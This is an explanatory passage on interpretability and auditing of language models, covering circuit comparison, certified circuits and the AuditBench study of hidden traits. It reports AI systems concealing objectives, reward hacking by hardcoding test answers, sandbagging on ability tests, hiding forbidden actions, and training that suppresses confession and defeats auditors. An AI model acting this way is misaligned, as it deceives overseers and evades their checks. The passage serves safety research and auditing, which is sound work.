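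To test this on known procedures, Sun and Toneva handwrote six transformers, each with a different procedure for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate.

Agreement was high between networks with the same procedure. Agreement averaged 0.43 across the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure can therefore separate very different methods and give similar ones intermediate scores. Braun and colleagues found that hidden values can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function, but the variants here show how much difference to expect within one procedure.

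The method also gave plausible results on the sentence-completion task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. Average agreement was 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. If a large model agrees closely with a small one, researchers could analyse the small one and apply the result to both.

A judge could use the test similarly, by comparing a learner with a reference network known to follow the intended procedure. But the judge still has to know which parts of a network are safe to alter. For the language models, that information came from circuits others had already found, so a mistake in identifying those circuits could affect the result.

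### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses one source of disagreement, the choice of examples. Its method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It deletes each example with probability p, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component (a unit or a connection) is "in" if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, allowing for sampling error, and "out" if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the component is undecided, and the method leaves it out of the final circuit.

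The guarantee covers the components that are "in" or "out". With 99.9% confidence, their status will stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where r is the following value rounded down:

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

In the main experiments on images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger sets of examples, the method can cover up to 59 changes.

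The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on the sentence-completion task with 58% fewer connections. On photographs, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. A judge should be cautious about the comparison with the full network, because a circuit that is more accurate than the network does not reproduce its behaviour. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%.

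The certificate does not guarantee that the network uses the circuit, or that another analyst's method would find it. Mahale's analysts could each certify that their own circuit is robust to changes in the examples and still disagree. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model.

All these methods also assume that nobody has designed the network to defeat them. Cryptographic results imply that some networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspector could find, even with full access to the weights.

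## Do auditors with internal access find more than auditors without it?

A judge who can't recover a network's whole procedure may still be able to tell whether it has a particular harmful habit. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by training a trait into a language model, not telling the auditors what it is, and counting how often they find it. Researchers can then compare auditors who only question the model with auditors who can also read or change its internal values.

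### Audits by people

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a model they had trained to conceal its objective, which was to "reward hack", or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, but could not identify them from their outputs alone.

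The first result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the team using it. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the objective. Trenton Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with AI agents, but they used the same model as Marks and colleagues, so their results still covered only one objective.

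### Fifty-six models with known traits

AuditBench has 14 traits. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular settings.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each trait into the language model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One version learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the trait, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues. During the audit, both versions received instructions that identified them as PRISM-4.

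At first the models often revealed their traits when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected replies that revealed a trait and had another model rewrite them to remove the admission. They trained some models only on the rewritten replies and trained others to avoid the original replies as well, which made those models less likely to reveal their traits. Combining two ways of implanting each trait with two ways of hiding it produced 56 models.

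The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and set the target's instructions, and it usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the trait. It made 16 attempts on each target with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

Several tools change how the auditor prompts the target without giving access to its internals. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues text outside the chat format. "Assisted" versions use a second model to write many varied prompts. The auditor could also read transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent.

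Two of the five internal tools steer the target by adding a fixed pattern to its internal values, one towards honesty and one towards confession. A sparse autoencoder splits the values into features, and a "logit lens" shows which words the target would predict from the values at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a language model that describes internal values in words.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Internal access | Success rate |
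|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| The other four internal tools, on average | Yes | about 38–39% |

The last figure is derived from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each kind of training, but the effect differed greatly between models. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For both groups with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

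Assisted text completion also worked better when the target had learned its trait from documents. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model that has learned to continue documents about PRISM-4 may produce more of them when given plain text, so the tool may succeed partly by recovering training material.

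### When questioning did as well

One trait was scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, auditors using only chat found the trait in one of 16 attempts. With the sparse autoencoder, they found it in eight, because it showed features connected with regulation and criticism of government, which led them to ask about AI policy. With the activation oracle, they found it in 14. But they found it in 15 with assisted prefilling and in 15 with assisted text completion, neither of which uses internal access.

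None of the internal tools helped the auditor find the trait of praising only Anthropic's researchers. With assisted user sampling, the auditor found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When these models wrote the user's messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

Ordinary chat was enough for some traits. It revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, while an auditor that also had Petri's transcripts succeeded in 37. The auditor with transcripts did better at finding a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, with 41 successes compared with 17 for chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, so they may miss milder traits. A newer version of Petri adds 70 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Alignment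 Science Blog*.

### Why internal access helped so little

An auditor with internal access can ask every question that an auditor without it can, so internal access cannot reduce what the auditor could discover. When an internal tool lowered the success rate, the cause was how the auditor used it. For example, honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. Petri's transcripts, which involve no internal access, caused a similar problem, as auditors that read them questioned the target only about a third as often.

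Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its evidence to matter less as agents improve, and models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 have since appeared.

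The choice of prompts also put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle all examined the target's internal values on 50 general prompts, which might not reveal a trait that appears only when the user works at Anthropic. The assisted tools let the auditor suggest what the prompts should be about. The benchmark therefore compares particular tools, and a better way to choose prompts might change their ranking.

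In other studies, auditors with internal access did better. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between a model's internal values before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

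Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested a tool built from two copies of the target model. One copy turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

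The training does not directly reward descriptions for being understandable to people or faithful to the model, so the two copies could use a phrase in a way that helps reconstruction but misleads a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they measured. This makes the tool more useful for suggesting what to investigate, but each suggestion still needs checking.

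### Do implanted traits resemble natural ones?

The traits in AuditBench may be easier to find than traits that develop in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues added each trait by short, narrow fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A trait that develops gradually from many kinds of data might be spread more widely. It would also not come from a set of 40,000 documents that text completion could recover.

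The way a model is trained can greatly affect how often auditors succeed. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 traits from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which group better represents future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on several kinds of models.

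An implanted trait may also be too weak to make a fair test, in which case an auditor who finds nothing may not have missed much. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which use Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. To pass, a model had to show its trait in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, uncovered the trait in all seven.

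Some evidence comes from traits that nobody implanted. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for problems in it. They found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They had no answer key for these cases, so they checked the findings by other methods, such as varying the prompts. This supports using internal tools on ordinary models, but case studies can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many traits the tool missed.

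### What a successful audit establishes

Every AuditBench model has an implanted trait, and the auditor knows to look for one, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a trait in a model that has none. The auditor also succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, whereas a real auditor would have to decide which guess to believe.

Finding one trait also does not show that there are no others. Llama already had some traits before the researchers trained it, so an auditor might correctly report one of these and still fail because it was not one the researchers had added. A model outside the experiment could have several harmful traits, and the most obvious one might distract the auditor from the rest.

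Finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden trait, and that an auditor detects 58% of these traits and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the model has a trait is

(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

Repeating an audit with the same tool may not reduce the chance of missing a trait by much, because the tool can miss the same trait every time. Using different tools may help more, since Petri and ordinary chat were good at finding different traits.

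A correct finding doesn't reveal the model's procedure. "Agrees with users' mistakes" describes a pattern in the model's answers, and that description counts as correct on the benchmark whatever causes the pattern. A hidden objective explains more, because one objective can account for many different actions. But someone who knows that a model seeks high scores still does not know how it predicts which answers will score well, or how those predictions change its output.

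### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey had helped trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

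One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so a judge who reads only its written steps may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, without waiting for an explanation of the whole network.

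Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. An investigator can check a tool's account of a known incident against other evidence, but it is harder to rely on the tool when it detects no problem.

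Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The paper's first author, Neel Nanda, had led the work that recovered the Clock procedure from a small transformer. Barez and colleagues treat this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" search for complete explanations as separate research programmes. They also list as an open problem the question of when safety requires a mechanistic explanation.

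### The case for explaining the whole network

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that complete explanations are more achievable than most researchers think. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models.

Many researchers believe that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own will store unrelated concepts in the same neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

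Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

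He reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main function and about 7% had two related functions, while 2–4% remained unexplained. How a neuron developed often explains a mixture of functions that looks arbitrary. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

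If Cammarata is right, auditors could study a model's neurons directly and might eventually check all of them. The main weakness of the audits described above is that they search for one trait at a time, which can never show that no others exist. A complete account of the neurons could show that, if it also explained how they work together.

Others doubt that the field is close to this. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The report also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. Hilton's estimate need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons produce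 an answer.

The number of neurons is also a problem for auditors with internal access. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model therefore has about 1.3 million neurons. If 3% of them could not be explained, as in Cammarata's estimate for Qwen, a trait could go unnoticed in the remaining 40,000 or so.

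inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether 90% of neurons have one main job, and plans a separate study to do so. But even accurate labels for every neuron might not identify the procedure. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, have very similar units but score their answers differently.
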